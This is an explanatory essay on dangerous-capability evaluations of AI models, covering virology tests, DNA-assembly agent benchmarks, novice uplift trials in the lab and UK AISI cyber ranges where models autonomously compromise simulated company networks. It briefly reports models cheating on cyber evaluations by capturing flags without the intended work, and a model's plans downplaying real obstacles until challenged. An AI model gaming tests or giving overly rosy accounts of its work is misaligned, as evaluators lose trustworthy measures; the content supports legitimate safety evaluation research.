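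They also point out that many people have such skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a biological engineering competition. Most of these people presumably had teachers, a working laboratory and no reason to hide, so the numbers show that basic skills are common, not that a lone amateur would acquire them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that secret programmes tend to organise themselves in ways that hinder learning.

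The two sides are partly discussing different tasks. Jia and colleagues ask whether a non-expert could complete the laboratory protocols for producing a pathogen. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers everything needed for a weapon, including producing it at scale, keeping it stable and spreading it, and says that each stage demands different skills. One can consistently believe that a determined novice could learn the laboratory work but would fail at a later stage. The two sides do disagree about whether basic skills are enough for some route to serious harm, and nobody can safely settle that by experiment.

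Their disagreement also affects what the tests can show. If Jia and colleagues are right, an attacker on the simplest route may never need help with obscure failures, so a model could do badly on VCT and still be dangerous. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, an attacker would still fail even with a model that does very well on VCT. Only trials with people can measure how much of a model's advice they can use in the lab. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes one such trial with models from mid-2025 and reports only tentative signs that they helped with tasks involving tacit knowledge.

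### How much a score is worth

VCT is a poor test for ruling out danger, because people can be competent in virology without passing it. If testers had set the pass mark at o3's score, about 95% of the expert virologists would have failed, although they do practical virology for a living. Models may be different, since one that can help with a whole project may also tend to know the answers to obscure questions, but nobody has shown this.

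AI Frontiers raised a related complaint that, as models improve, developers may set their thresholds for concern so high that real virologists, who have enough skill to do serious damage, would fall below them. A threshold well under the experts' average would avoid this, but leading models passed any such threshold long ago, so it could only help with weaker models.

A pass here is stronger evidence of capability than a pass on WMDP was. A model that gets 61% where specialists get 22% can probably give better written advice on a narrow virology problem than most people an amateur could ask. That advice is most useful to someone who already has the manual skills and can recognise a bad suggestion. SecureBio's scientists worked with a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that had no safeguards and said that it gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks, although the experts still had to supply judgement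 that the model lacked.

A model that fails 39% of VCT's questions could still be very useful. OpenAI notes that errors compound over the steps of an experiment, and if a project ran into five problems as hard as VCT's, a model with a 61% chance of solving each would solve them all only 8% of the time. But by the same calculation, a virologist with a 22% chance on each would succeed about once in 2,000 projects, and virologists finish projects far more often than that. They can repeat an experiment, ask a colleague or try several remedies until one works, and someone with a chatbot can do many of the same things. Most of the problems virologists face are also presumably easier than the ones they chose for the test.

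None of this shows that a high-scoring model would let an amateur carry out an attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says it is difficult to be fully confident whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons. The company applies the safeguards it would need if the model could provide that help.

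## Biology tasks completed step by step in software

In a troubleshooting question, someone else has already chosen the experiment and noticed that it failed, so the model only has to give one answer. In other tests, the model gets instructions, some software and a time limit, and must complete a whole piece of work. It decides what to do first, runs programs, reads the results and hands in a finished product, such as a design or a working script. Researchers call a model that works this way an agent.

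An agent's mistakes affect the later steps of a task, whereas a wrong answer on an exam has no effect on the next question. For example, someone planning a holiday who writes down the wrong arrival date will book the hotel and the train for the wrong day, however carefully they make each booking.

### How small errors add up

Suppose that a job has n steps, that every step has to succeed, and that each one succeeds with probability p regardless of what happened before it. Then:

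chance of finishing the job = pⁿ

| Success at each step | Chance of finishing 10 steps | Chance of finishing 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

A model that succeeds at 90% of steps finishes a ten-step job 35% of the time, and one that succeeds at 98% finishes it 82% of the time. The two models are 47 percentage points apart on the whole job but only eight points apart on a test of single steps, where a few badly written questions could hide the difference. A long task can therefore still distinguish between models after tests of its individual steps are saturated.

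It also means that models can go from failing a long task to passing it suddenly. A model that is 95% reliable at each step finishes a 50-step job 8% of the time, while a successor that is 99% reliable at each step finishes it 61% of the time. A developer who had tested the first model only on the whole job would have had little warning of this increase.

Real steps are rarely independent, though. A model that notices its mistakes can go back and fix them. If it repairs a share r of its errors, then:

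chance that a step ends up right = p + (1 − p) × r

A model that gets 90% of steps right the first time and repairs four out of five errors gets 98% right in the end. It finishes a ten-step job 82% of the time, compared with 35% without the repairs.

Errors can also be concentrated in a few jobs. A model that misunderstands its instructions in one job out of ten, gets every step of that job wrong, and makes no other errors will get 90% of steps right on average and also finish 90% of its jobs. Scores on single steps therefore don't reliably predict how often a model will finish a job, so testers have to give it the whole job.

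A decent average score can hide a high chance of failure. In a trial by Anthropic, experts with PhD-level training used Claude Opus 4.5 to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. Their protocols averaged a score of 0.668 out of 1 and 5.8 critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic says that even one critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable. If the failures were independent and equally likely, about one protocol in 1,100 would have none. The real share could be higher, since failures probably cluster in the worst protocols, but an average score of 0.668 doesn't mean that two-thirds of the protocols would work.

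### ABC-Bench

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three tasks that an agent can do on a computer. In the first, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that a supplier can make and that join into a given longer sequence. In the second, it programs a liquid-handling robot, a machine that moves measured amounts of liquid between small containers, to join the pieces. The third tests whether the agent can get past the checks DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders.

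For the robot job, the agent can search the web, write and run code, and test its program on a simulated robot. It then submits the program, and a computer checks whether the program runs, measures the right volumes, and moves and heats the liquids correctly. The agent gets partial credit for each criterion it meets. Liu and colleagues gave each model ten attempts at each job.

They also recruited biologists with PhDs or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of relevant laboratory work and two years of programming in Python. The biologists could not use AI. They had up to five hours for each job and earned $200 for each one they finished. They spent a total of 175 hours on the three jobs.

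| | Designing DNA pieces | Programming the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71* | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70* | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00* | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Experts' average | 0.33 | 0.20 |

An asterisk marks a model that refused at least half of the problems, which makes its score less reliable. Refusals affected the third job more, with three models refusing every problem and a fourth refusing more than 90%. The other four scored between 0.39 and 0.78, while the experts averaged 0.22.

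Liu and colleagues report that every model outperformed the median expert on all three jobs, although on the third this can apply only to the four models that attempted it properly. On at least one job, designing DNA pieces, the median expert was easy to beat. Kimi K2.5's score of 0.75 put it at the 58th percentile of the twelve experts, so about five of them did at least as well. The twelve averaged only 0.33, so the other seven must have scored close to zero.

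Programming probably explains many of the experts' low scores. Liu and colleagues corrected slips such as wrong indentation before marking, but still found errors in the logic of the experts' code as well as in their biology. Biologists would normally design DNA pieces with a web tool or by hand, not by writing a script. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, an account of the same work, acknowledges that models most consistently outperformed the experts at coding. The results therefore show that models can do these jobs, but the scores probably exaggerate how much better models are than biologists working in their usual way.

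The third job was the hardest, or tied for hardest, in all four cases where models attempted it. Liu and colleagues think this is because the first two jobs draw on published methods, while the third needs new reasoning. The results fit that explanation, but with only one job of that kind, it is hard to tell whether the models lack creativity or the job is simply more difficult. Some of the strongest models on the first two jobs refused the third, so the best unrestricted score might have been higher than 0.78.

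A more basic limit on what ABC-Bench can show about a long project is that each model starts each job afresh. The three jobs represent steps on one possible route to a dangerous piece of DNA, but a bad design in the first doesn't spoil the model's work in the second. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) also object in *DRYLAB-Bench* that only the third job tests a dual-use ability and that the agents had only general-purpose software. An attacker with specialist tools might get better results from the same model.

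### Running the scripts on a real robot

In June 2025, Liu and colleagues tested whether success on a computer carried over to a laboratory by having OpenAI's o4-mini-high write programs for a real robot. A human assistant gave the model the instructions for a commercial DNA-joining kit, webcam photographs of the robot's work surface, the locations of the liquids and DNA, and the DNA's starting concentration. The model had to calculate the volumes itself.

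The model's programs often failed at first, usually because it had used the wrong name for a piece of equipment or the wrong command for the robot's gripper. The assistant pasted in the error message, and the model consistently fixed the problem on the first try. Once a program ran, nobody changed it. All three experiments produced the intended DNA, which Liu and colleagues confirmed by sequencing it.

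The model did better in the laboratory than in the simulated version of the job, which seems surprising because real work usually leaves less room for error. Liu and colleagues suggest that in the simulation the model didn't always check its work, although it had the software to do so. In the laboratory, the assistant kept running the program and passing on the error messages until the errors were gone, so the model fixed mistakes that would otherwise have lowered its score.

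Three successes are encouraging for anyone who wants to automate ordinary biology, but they can't establish a high success rate. A model that succeeded 37% of the time would still get three out of three about one time in twenty. The experiment was also close to the easiest real one available, because the kit included DNA meant to show that the process works.

### Anthropic's long-form virology tasks

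Anthropic uses longer tasks that are closer to a biological threat. It developed two with SecureBio and the firms Deloitte and Signature Science to test whether an AI agent can design every step of a complex process for acquiring a virus. Anthropic was already using such tasks for its Claude 4 models in May 2025.

Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable. In July 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 5 had scored 0.802 on one task and 0.872 on the other, and in September it reported scores of 0.81 and 0.87 for Claude Mythos 5.1. For Opus 5, the company tested several versions, including one without safeguards, and reported the highest score for each test. This is sensible for a safety test because it keeps refusals from being mistaken for inability, but it means that 0.802 estimates the most the model can do, not its usual performance. With slightly worse luck on the attempts, that score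 could have fallen below 0.80.

Crossing the mark made little practical difference, because Anthropic was already treating less capable models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, as if they had reached its threshold for help with known weapons. But Anthropic could no longer point to a low score. The marking is automatic, so a high score shows that the model can produce a plan that satisfies the marking scheme, but not that the plan would work.

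Anthropic also uses a related SecureBio test of whether a model can get DNA designs past suppliers' checks. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten targets. Anthropic now doubts that the score is a good measure of real success and plans to drop the test. The automatic marking can reject designs that might work and accept others that would not, which raises both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

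A longer, harmless task showed a difference between Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that shorter tests had not. On Anthropic's automated biology tests, including the sequence-design tests it uses for its highest threshold, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic then gave each model 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to plan and run a protein-design project by itself. The goal was to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical related protein.

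Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. Anthropic ran an early version of Opus 5 twice. One run gave up on telling the two proteins apart and produced 17 unranked designs. The other produced no designs and had no output for its last eight hours. Both runs got stuck checking their own work and used up the time they needed for the task, although the ability to find and repair errors should make a long job easier.

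This was one run of Mythos 5 and two of Opus 5, so the gap could be partly luck. The finished version of Opus 5 might also have done better. Still, the arithmetic would lead one to expect models that look similar on short tasks to differ more on a long one, as they did here.

### What the software leaves out

In the robot experiment, the model wrote the code. People chose and bought the kit, loaded the robot, and told the model what was in each container. Afterwards they put the finished DNA into bacteria and had it sequenced. Liu and colleagues say the most important limitation of ABC-Bench is that an agent can largely complete its tasks by writing code once it has found and understood the relevant information. A real project also needs someone to obtain the materials, keep the equipment working and do the manual steps that no robot does.

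Failed attempts also take much less time on a computer and use up no laboratory materials. When a program crashes, an error message usually shows what went wrong within seconds, and the model can try again at once. A failed experiment may take two weeks and produce only an empty dish, which could have several causes. Five failed attempts would take ten weeks and use up materials each time. A model that fixes four out of five errors in its code may fix far fewer in someone else's laboratory, in which case its chance of finishing falls towards the lower figures in the table.

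The time scales also differ. The experts had five hours for each ABC-Bench job and the protein-design project lasted a day, while the anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk took five years. Experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 found problems that matter most in long projects. Anthropic reports that the model's plans didn't account for how errors build up over many steps, and that they ignored stated limits on laboratory space and staff. The plans were also optimistic, and the model's answers played down real obstacles until a user challenged them. Users who knew what to challenge caught more of the mistakes, while others carried them into later work.

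A model's failure on a software task is also hard to interpret. Most of these tests require the model to do the whole job alone, but an attacker may need help with only part of it. Someone who already has a web tool for designing DNA pieces loses little if the model designs them badly, and someone with laboratory training can correct mistakes in a plan that would stop a beginner. Failing to finish alone is good evidence that the model couldn't run an attack from start to finish, but much weaker evidence about what a person could do with its help.

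## Trials with novices at the screen and at the laboratory bench

Researchers have begun to run uplift trials to find out what people can do with a model's help. Some participants attempt a task with a model, and others attempt it with only the internet. The task is still a safe proxy, but it resembles the threat task more closely than a test of the model alone does, because it includes the user.

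The most reliable design is a randomised controlled trial, which assigns novices at random to work with or without the model. If novices chose for themselves, those who chose the model might already be better at the task. The group without the model (the control group) also needs internet access, because a novice who succeeds with the model might have done just as well with a search engine.

Keeping AI away from a control group is hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, warns that participants can use commercial models after hours, and that a bonus for success gives them a reason to. But it also notes that incentives can greatly affect performance, so a trial without a bonus may understate what people can do.

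*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support. In the largest laboratory trial so far, for example, the group with access to AI models did slightly worse on the main measure.

### Novices at the screen

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on computer-based biology tasks. Ten, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, spent two months on written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program in Python. Each typically did one long coding task, with or without models, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Participants working with models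 could use several leading ones from mid-2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The tasks came from eight benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and ABC-Bench. Across all of them, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so for success rates p₁ with models and p₀ without:

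odds ratio = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)]

The accuracy itself rose about three and a half times. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gain. It varied a great deal between tasks, though:

| Test | Average score, internet only | Average score with models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
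| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| ABC-Bench, designing DNA pieces | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Long-Form Virology was the exception in the table, as people without models did just as well as people with them. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the published paper that described the method they needed, so the task mostly required them to interpret it. Models may therefore have helped on the other tasks largely by finding information that the novices could not find themselves. The Long-Form Virology result is less certain than the others because Zhang and colleagues accidentally left out part of the instructions and models refused some requests.

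Experts had taken four of the benchmarks without AI, and novices using models outscored them on three, including VCT, on which virologists had averaged about 22%. On the fourth, a molecular biology test, the experts scored 32.5% and the novices 25.3%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and the novices probably had longer, since the researchers recorded their progress every half hour.

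More surprisingly, models working alone often did better than novices using them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, almost twice as high as novices with models. Some novices presumably asked poor questions or rejected good answers, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants had found questions from that exam online, so I don't give this exception much weight.

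Ten people answered all the written questions, and some participants had tested language models before, so a different group of novices might have gained more or less. Everyone also knew whether they had a model, which could have affected how hard they tried.

When participants reported 100% confidence, their average accuracy was only about 45% with models and 35% without them. Overconfidence can do more harm in a laboratory than in an exam, because acting on a wrong answer can waste a week's work.

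### Novices at the bench

The nonprofit Active Site ran its laboratory trial from June to August 2025, with models of the same generation. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The trial had 153 participants, compared with ten or fewer in earlier laboratory studies of this kind. They were recruited around Boston, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences.

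The researchers randomly assigned 77 novices to use models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. They worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour course on using language models, but no training in laboratory technique. The researchers gave them goals without instructions, so they had to find a procedure and pick the materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The models had no safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial came closer to measuring ability without safeguards.

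The five tasks were modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence and used a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues chose as their main measure the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

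Active Site gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Joining DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with models and five without completed the core tasks. On individual tasks, people with models usually did a little better, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference was closest to significant for growing cells, where people with models also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

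Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps. More people in the model group completed every step except the last step of joining DNA. So the models seem to have helped people get started and get further, though few finished.

The researchers combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and in people's ability. They estimated that access to AI models makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. The estimated probability of any benefit is about 86%. This analysis is more sensitive than counting the nine people who finished, but the researchers chose it after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

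### What nine successes can show

Suppose five of 76 novices complete a task without an AI model and four of 77 complete it with one. The model could still improve novices' chances considerably, because so few succeeded that one or two lucky completions could have changed the result.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, that would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. This chance, called the trial's power, fell because so few people in either group finished.

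Five people in the internet group succeeded, and four in the model group did. For the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level, 13 people in the model group (17%) would have had to succeed.

The researchers recalculated the trial's statistical power using the success rate they observed in the internet group, which was 6.6%. If models doubled the odds of finishing, raising the success rate to about 12%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If models tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance was 73%.

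Suppose someone thought before the trial that models were equally likely to double the odds or have no effect. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a result of "no significant difference" would lower the probability of a doubling only from 50% to 40%. If the possible effect were a tripling instead, its probability would fall from 50% to 22%. The actual result is somewhat stronger evidence against a benefit because the model group did slightly worse, but it still can't rule out a benefit large enough to matter. It is good evidence against the huge benefit one might have expected from models that outscored virologists on VCT.

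Experts also expected a benefit. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results. The group included biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions.

| | Internet only | Models and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
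| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters' median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Actual success rate | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, although they knew the work best. Their forecast for people without any AI was more than four times too high. With only 17 virologists, this could be due to chance, but it is a warning against relying on experts' intuition about what novices can do. Hong and colleagues, by contrast, had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without one.

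The results made forecasters slightly less worried. Parry and colleagues asked them how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the results, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### Unskilled hands or bad advice

One possible explanation for the trial's results is that the models gave good advice but the novices lacked the manual skill to follow it. The DNA task seemed to support this. Before starting bench work, participants had to work out which of 17 supplied pieces of DNA would join into the required products, and by what method. They could do this entirely on a computer, so one would expect a model to be especially useful for this step.

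In the model group, 60 people requested materials, and the original analysis coded 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 made the right DNA, so 44 people appeared to have failed at the bench despite having the right materials.

Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and other researchers from SecureBio and RAND re-examined this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), using the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. Requesting the right DNA therefore didn't show that someone had chosen it, so the researchers recoded each person's choice according to what they had used in their last attempt.

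| | Original coding | After recoding |
|---|---|---|
| People who requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| People with a workable choice | 56 | 29 |
| People who made the right DNA | 12 | 12 |
| Success among those with a workable choice | 21% | 41% |

Of the 60, 27 used the wrong pieces and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. So 31 people failed because their plan could not have worked, however skilfully they carried it out, while 17 had a workable plan but failed at the bench.

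Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the success rate at the bench "could be as high as" 41%. The people who chose the right materials may have been more capable in general, and the others might have failed at the bench even with those materials. The 41% also doesn't measure uplift, because there is no comparison with people in the internet group who reached the same point.

It does give a rough idea of the difference better advice might have made. If all 60 people had started with a workable choice and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have made the right DNA. That is 32% of the whole model group. In the trial, 16% of the model group and 18% of the internet group succeeded. The true figure would probably be lower than 32%, for the reasons above, but even a much smaller improvement would have put the model group ahead.

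Wrong answers from the models may explain part of this. Hong and colleagues had already reported that models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials for this task. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Some participants may also have given the models too little information, since a novice doesn't know which details matter.

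A new model may give novices better advice as soon as it is released, but it doesn't improve their manual skill. If the novices had failed only because they lacked that skill, the result might have held for years. But many of them failed with a bad plan, so the result became less reassuring as models improved.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that 2025 models made, and that they cope much better with poorly written prompts. The second improvement could matter as much as the first for novices, who write many such prompts. But these findings are about the models' advice, and nobody has yet shown that novices who follow the new advice succeed more often. Seventeen people had a workable plan and still failed at the bench, so manual skill was still an obstacle. These results give some support to both sides of the dispute over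 tacit knowledge.

### Differences from a real attack

The trial could understate what an attacker would gain from a model. Participants could use their models only during the sessions and could not study the subject at home, while an attacker could work on it every evening for a year. Many participants also seem to have used the models poorly. Two in five never uploaded a picture, which can help a model identify what went wrong, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. However, participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, so it isn't clear that more practice of the same kind would have helped.

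The participants were also novices, and people with laboratory training might gain more from the same model. Luca Righetti, another senior author of the trial, writes in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that trials with teams of experts are essential but would be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, and success is hard to define when the work is new.

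Other features of the trial made the work easier than a real attack. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy materials or hide what they were doing. Hong and colleagues had simplified some tasks, especially joining DNA, and participants did each task separately instead of using what they made in one for the next. According to Active Site, the virus they produced is also generally considered simpler to make than influenza. Someone who completed all three tasks would still have been far from having a weapon.

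These features helped both groups, so they affect how often anyone would succeed more than how much a model adds. But a model that cannot help with buying equipment would add less to a real project than to the trial. An attacker without a model might also ask questions on a forum or consult an acquaintance, which the researchers did not allow. If so, the comparison was slightly too favourable to the models.

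Novices with models might therefore achieve a success rate higher than 5.2%, and the 1.42 is not a fixed measure of how much models help. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case.

### The missing trial with 2026 models

By November 2026, nobody appeared to have published a laboratory trial of novices using that year's models. Active Site says it is committed to repeating its own trial. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters what a repeat in 2026 would find, and the median forecast was that 7% of the model group would complete the core tasks, rising to 11% by 2030. The forecasters knew the original results but had not seen the reanalysis, which gives a reason to expect higher completion rates.

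A repeat would need more people or easier tasks to avoid the same problem. If 7% of the model group succeeded and the internet group did as well as before, a trial of the same size would be too small to detect the difference. The researchers could instead use progress through the steps as their main outcome. This would let them detect smaller effects, although getting halfway is weaker evidence that someone could finish.

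Such trials are also slow. Righetti says four people worked on this one for more than a year, and that AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with his figures of about $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. He thinks the shortage of people who can run trials is a bigger obstacle than money.

Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and deciding whether to release it, so they can't wait for a trial like this each time. Righetti suggests running one about every six months and using the results to check how informative the quicker tests are. A company could keep releasing models in between, and tighten its safeguards if a trial showed that the models helped novices more than expected. He limits this proposal to releases that a company can at least partly reverse, because a worrying result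 six months later would come too late if anyone could already download the model.

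## Hacking tests from single puzzles to whole networks

A laboratory trial takes many people weeks of manual work. A hacking test takes hardly any, because an AI model that can type commands into a computer can carry out much of an attack by itself. Testers can let it attack computers they own, see how far it gets and start again the next day, so they have made hacking tests far more realistic than biology tests. Models have also progressed through the harder hacking tests faster. By December 2026, two OpenAI models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built.

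The lowest rung is knowledge, which the cybersecurity questions in WMDP cover, and single puzzles come next.

### Capture-the-flag puzzles

Goemans and colleagues chose capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver searches for a hidden string, as proxies. Hackers have long set each other these puzzles in competitions, so testers had a ready supply and records of how people had done on them.

Researchers at Stanford University used those records to build Cybench, which they released in August 2024. It has 40 puzzles from four competitions. They rated each puzzle's difficulty by how long the fastest team had taken to solve it, from two minutes to almost 25 hours. Without hints, the models of 2024 solved only puzzles that had taken the fastest team 11 minutes or less.

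Knowing that a model can solve puzzles that take a good team ten minutes is more informative than knowing that it solved 18% of a set. But the fastest team isn't typical. If the quickest of 200 teams needs ten minutes for a puzzle, most of the others may need an hour, and some may never finish. A puzzle can also be slow for people but quick for a model, for instance because it involves reading a lot of code.

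Cybench remained a useful test of hacking ability for about a year and a half. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of Cybench's puzzles when allowed many attempts at each.

Models also improved on AISI's own hacking tasks. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from the government department that AISI belongs to, success on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. In 2025, a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time. The department said the length of some cyber tasks that models could finish alone was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026, AISI reported a doubling every few months, and recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

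Even a perfect score on puzzles doesn't establish how well a model would hack a real network. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, describes puzzles as unrealistic, too simple, and poor at representing the monitoring that a real attacker has to avoid. Puzzle setters also make sure that a solution exists, so a solver who gets stuck knows it is worth carrying on. And a model may find the hidden string without doing the hacking the setter intended. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

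### The Last Ones

A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model can attempt a whole attack. Experts build AISI's ranges from computers, services and weaknesses, arranged so that each step of the attack leads to the next. The attack in "The Last Ones", which imitates the network of a small, weakly defended company, has 32 steps, so testers can see how far a model got even if it didn't finish.

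Claude Opus 4.6, which had nearly cleared Cybench, completed an average of 16 steps. If every step were equally difficult, that average would imply a success rate of about 95% per step, and the model would have finished about one attempt in five. It never finished, presumably because it kept getting stuck on steps that were much harder than the others. The number of steps completed is therefore only a rough guide to how close a model is to completing the attack.

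In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 was the second, finishing in 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in about 6 of 10 attempts in May, but could not check this figure against AISI's own page.

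Ten attempts each are too few to be sure that the success rate doubled. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, their results would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. Even a real doubling could come from a small improvement at each step. By the formula for multi-step tasks, a model's chance of finishing 32 steps rises from 30% to 60% if its success rate at each step rises from 96.3% to 98.4%.

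After Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access to the network, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The range had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. AISI also expected that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models, and it began building harder ones.

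### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, the hardest of its new ranges, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, helped review the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research and has separate corporate, management and research networks. The range has many of the protections a careful company would use, such as a special workstation for administrators and software that guards each computer against attack.

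AISI planted a route for the model to find in The Last Ones, but not in Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, describes the aim of Zero Energy as testing whether models can discover a route by themselves in a company network with an expert-reviewed security design.

Tests with planted weaknesses may greatly overstate what models can do. The consultancy Booz Allen found that models scored close to the maximum on a planted flaw, but that all nine models scored zero on a real flaw in a large piece of software. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* points out that Booz Allen's report also says some of Anthropic's models spotted the real flaw, so the zero may understate what those models can do.

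Each model began on a machine connected to the Zero Energy network, without a login. AISI told it to take control of the research network and gave it no hints. To prove it had succeeded, the model had to submit a secret belonging to the administrator's account, much as it would with the hidden string from a puzzle.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
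| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on X, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Anews, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours*, 2026). AISI had raised its forecasts throughout the year, but models still improved faster than it expected. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* notes that GPT-6 Astra came out only five months after a model first finished The Last Ones.

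Twelve successes in twelve runs are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break into this network. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would get twelve out of twelve only about one time in twenty. But all the runs were on the same network. If AISI happened to leave the kind of mistake the model is good at finding, the model could exploit it every time and still do badly on other networks.

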